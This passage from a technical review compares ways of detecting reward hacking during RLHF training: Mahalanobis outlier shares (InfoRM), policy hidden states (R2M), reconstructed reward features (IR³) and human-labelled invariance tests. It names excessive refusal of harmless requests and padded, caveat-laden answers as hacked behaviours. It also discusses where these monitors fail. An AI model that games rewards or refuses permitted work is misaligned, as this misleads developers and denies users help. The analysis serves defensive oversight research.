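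Miao and colleagues' stopping rule ends training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. This suits a sudden jump but not a gradual decline. If the change doubled at every evaluation, the rule would not trigger until the eleventh evaluation, when the change was about a thousand times its original size. They acknowledge that their monitoring involves some delay and requires generating answers to test prompts.

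### Distance from the starting model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the clusters with a test of each answer. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ now be the mean and covariance of the starting model's answers in the compressed representation. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer $s$ is

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu).$$

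The Mahalanobis distance $d$ measures how far an answer is from the average of the starting model's answers, relative to how much those answers vary in each direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as five standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only half a standard deviation where it is 1. If the starting model's answers are normally distributed, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each new answer. Answers with a p-value below 0.01 count as outliers, and their share is the warning signal. About 1% of the starting model's own answers should be outliers.

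Miao and colleagues tested four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 prompt sets. With ordinary reward models, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 marked as reward hacking had much larger distances than the policy's other answers, but ordinary Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate the two groups. The researchers also tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's. This win rate is closer to a measure of quality than a list of faults is, and it fell late in training for policies trained against ordinary reward models.

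One experiment used a rise in the outlier share as an alarm to stop a Llama 2 run. Stopping early gave a better policy than finishing the run or training with a KL penalty, on both AlpacaFarm and the helpfulness prompts, so the alarm must have come early enough to save a useful checkpoint. The low outlier shares in runs with InfoRM are also encouraging, but runs on four models are far fewer than the 59 healthy runs needed to show a false-alarm rate below 5%.

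False alarms are a particular concern because the test combines many dimensions. Suppose a developer applied it directly to a 128-number representation, and a policy's answers had the same average as the starting model's but were 20% more spread out in every direction. The test would mark about three quarters of them as outliers. Miao and colleagues transform the representations first, which would change this figure. They also discard the starting model's outliers before testing, which makes the remaining data fit a normal distribution better but could make other harmless answers look extreme.

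An outlier may also be an unusually good answer. As a partial check, GPT-4 judged the policy's answers individually, and those without the three faults mostly stayed close to the starting model's. But in an ordinary reward model's representation, many outliers were not faulty, so the method depends on the bottleneck. The evidence is also mostly plots, and GPT-4 looked for faults but did not assess whether the most distant answers were better than the originals.

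The theory in the same paper gives a reason for caution. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features $h$ of an answer, with true weights $\theta^*$ and estimated weights $\hat\theta$. If the estimated weights lie within a known margin $B$ of the true ones, then

$$\big|(\theta^* - \hat\theta)^\top h\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{B}\;\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}.$$

When the average features are zero, the right-hand side of the bound grows with the distance of the answer. Miao and colleagues use this to justify penalising distant answers, since their rewards may be too high. But the bound is symmetric, so those rewards could equally be too low. Distance therefore indicates where a reward model is unreliable, but other evidence is needed to tell whether it is overrating the answers.

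As with the other penalties, training against the distance would make it less useful as a warning. InfoRM's collapse on mathematics in Yang and colleagues' experiment would be a good test of the outlier signals, because a wrong solution can look much like a right one. Nobody seems to have computed either signal on that run.

More recent comparisons between ensembles and InfoRM concern training rather than detection. Miao and colleagues report that, on helpfulness prompts with Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answers in 49.2% of comparisons and those of a policy trained on an averaged ensemble in 15.3%. This suggests that InfoRM is the better reward model for training, but it doesn't show which method gives better warning of over-optimisation.

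### Policy hidden states and named features

While the outlier signals use the reward model's internal activity, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (January 2026) uses the policy's. It reports that two answers with the same preference label have more similar hidden states (the activity inside the policy's layers) than two with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. Its method, R2M, feeds the hidden states from the policy's last layer into the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model after each step of policy training.

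R2M improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. With Llama 3 as the policy, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states evidently carried useful information.

R2M is a remedy for over-optimisation, however, and does not warn developers when it occurs. A developer could try to detect it by measuring how much the updated reward model's scores differ from the original's on the same answers. This would be risky because the updates involve no human judgement and simply treat the highest-scoring answer in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. If the original model overrates apologies, the new training pairs will favour apologies too, and the two models may continue to agree.

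The experiment is also relevant to unusual answers, because policies trained with R2M moved further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, and still won more often. This is direct evidence that a policy can move further away and improve, although KL divergence is not the same as distance in InfoRM's representation.

None of these signals identifies what the policy is exploiting. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to identify it by reconstructing the reward from the policy's behaviour. They take one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting model, and train a new network to pick out the trained policy's answer. In tests with known reward models, the network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true scores. A sparse autoencoder then splits each score into contributions from simpler features. The method flags a feature if it raises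 the scores of known hacked answers and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above normal.

On data with a length bias, this produced 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. To test detection, Beigi and colleagues ranked hacked and other answers by the total contribution of the flagged features. The table gives the probability that a hacked answer ranks above a normal one; guessing would score 0.5.

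| Type of hacking | Original reward | Simple rule, such as length | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Length bias | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These results are good for ranking answers, but classifying individual answers would still produce many errors. If scores for hacked and other answers are normally distributed with the same spread, a value of 0.88 means catching about half the hacked answers while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Hacking is easier to detect across a whole run than in a single answer. If 5% of answers became hacked, the share flagged would rise from 5% to about 7.3%. With 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, that difference would be just over two standard errors from zero.

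Beigi and colleagues also tested whether they could remove the flagged features without losing desirable behaviour. In the refusal experiment, one correction cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, so the flagged features apparently did not reflect useful caution. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it is meant to detect, so it may miss new kinds. It also runs after training. A developer could apply it to saved checkpoints, but might need many answer pairs for each one, since accuracy improved substantially as the number of pairs rose from 5,000 to 50,000.

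### The case for an invariance test

The table compares what each method requires and can show.

| Signal | New human labels at each checkpoint | Evidence on false alarms | Can name a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | About 780 to detect a four-point change | 6% to 9% with Patel's preferred design, on simulated data | Yes, by matching pairs on a suspected feature |
| Models from random halves | None | No alarm threshold tested | No |
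| Ensemble variance | None | No alarm threshold tested | No |
| InfoRM outliers | None | Too few healthy runs | Only by reading the outliers |
| IR³ features | None, but needs known hacked answers | Tested on answers, not on whole runs | Yes, for known kinds of hacking |

An invariance test is unlikely to give an earlier warning than ensemble variance or an outlier share. A developer can compute either of those as soon as the policy has written its answers, while an invariance test has to wait for people to label them. But because the test uses human judgements of the new answers, it can detect an error that all the reward models share, as long as the annotators don't share it too. Inflated scores can still make the test reject invariance before quality falls.

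It would therefore make sense to monitor outliers or disagreement throughout training and buy human labels when either rises. Labellers should first compare each flagged answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. This directly tests whether the unusual answers are worse, which none of the automatic signals can establish. If people prefer the starting model's answer 70% of the time, about 50 comparisons are enough to detect this with 80% power. If the flagged answers are worse, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and use an invariance test to look for the cause.
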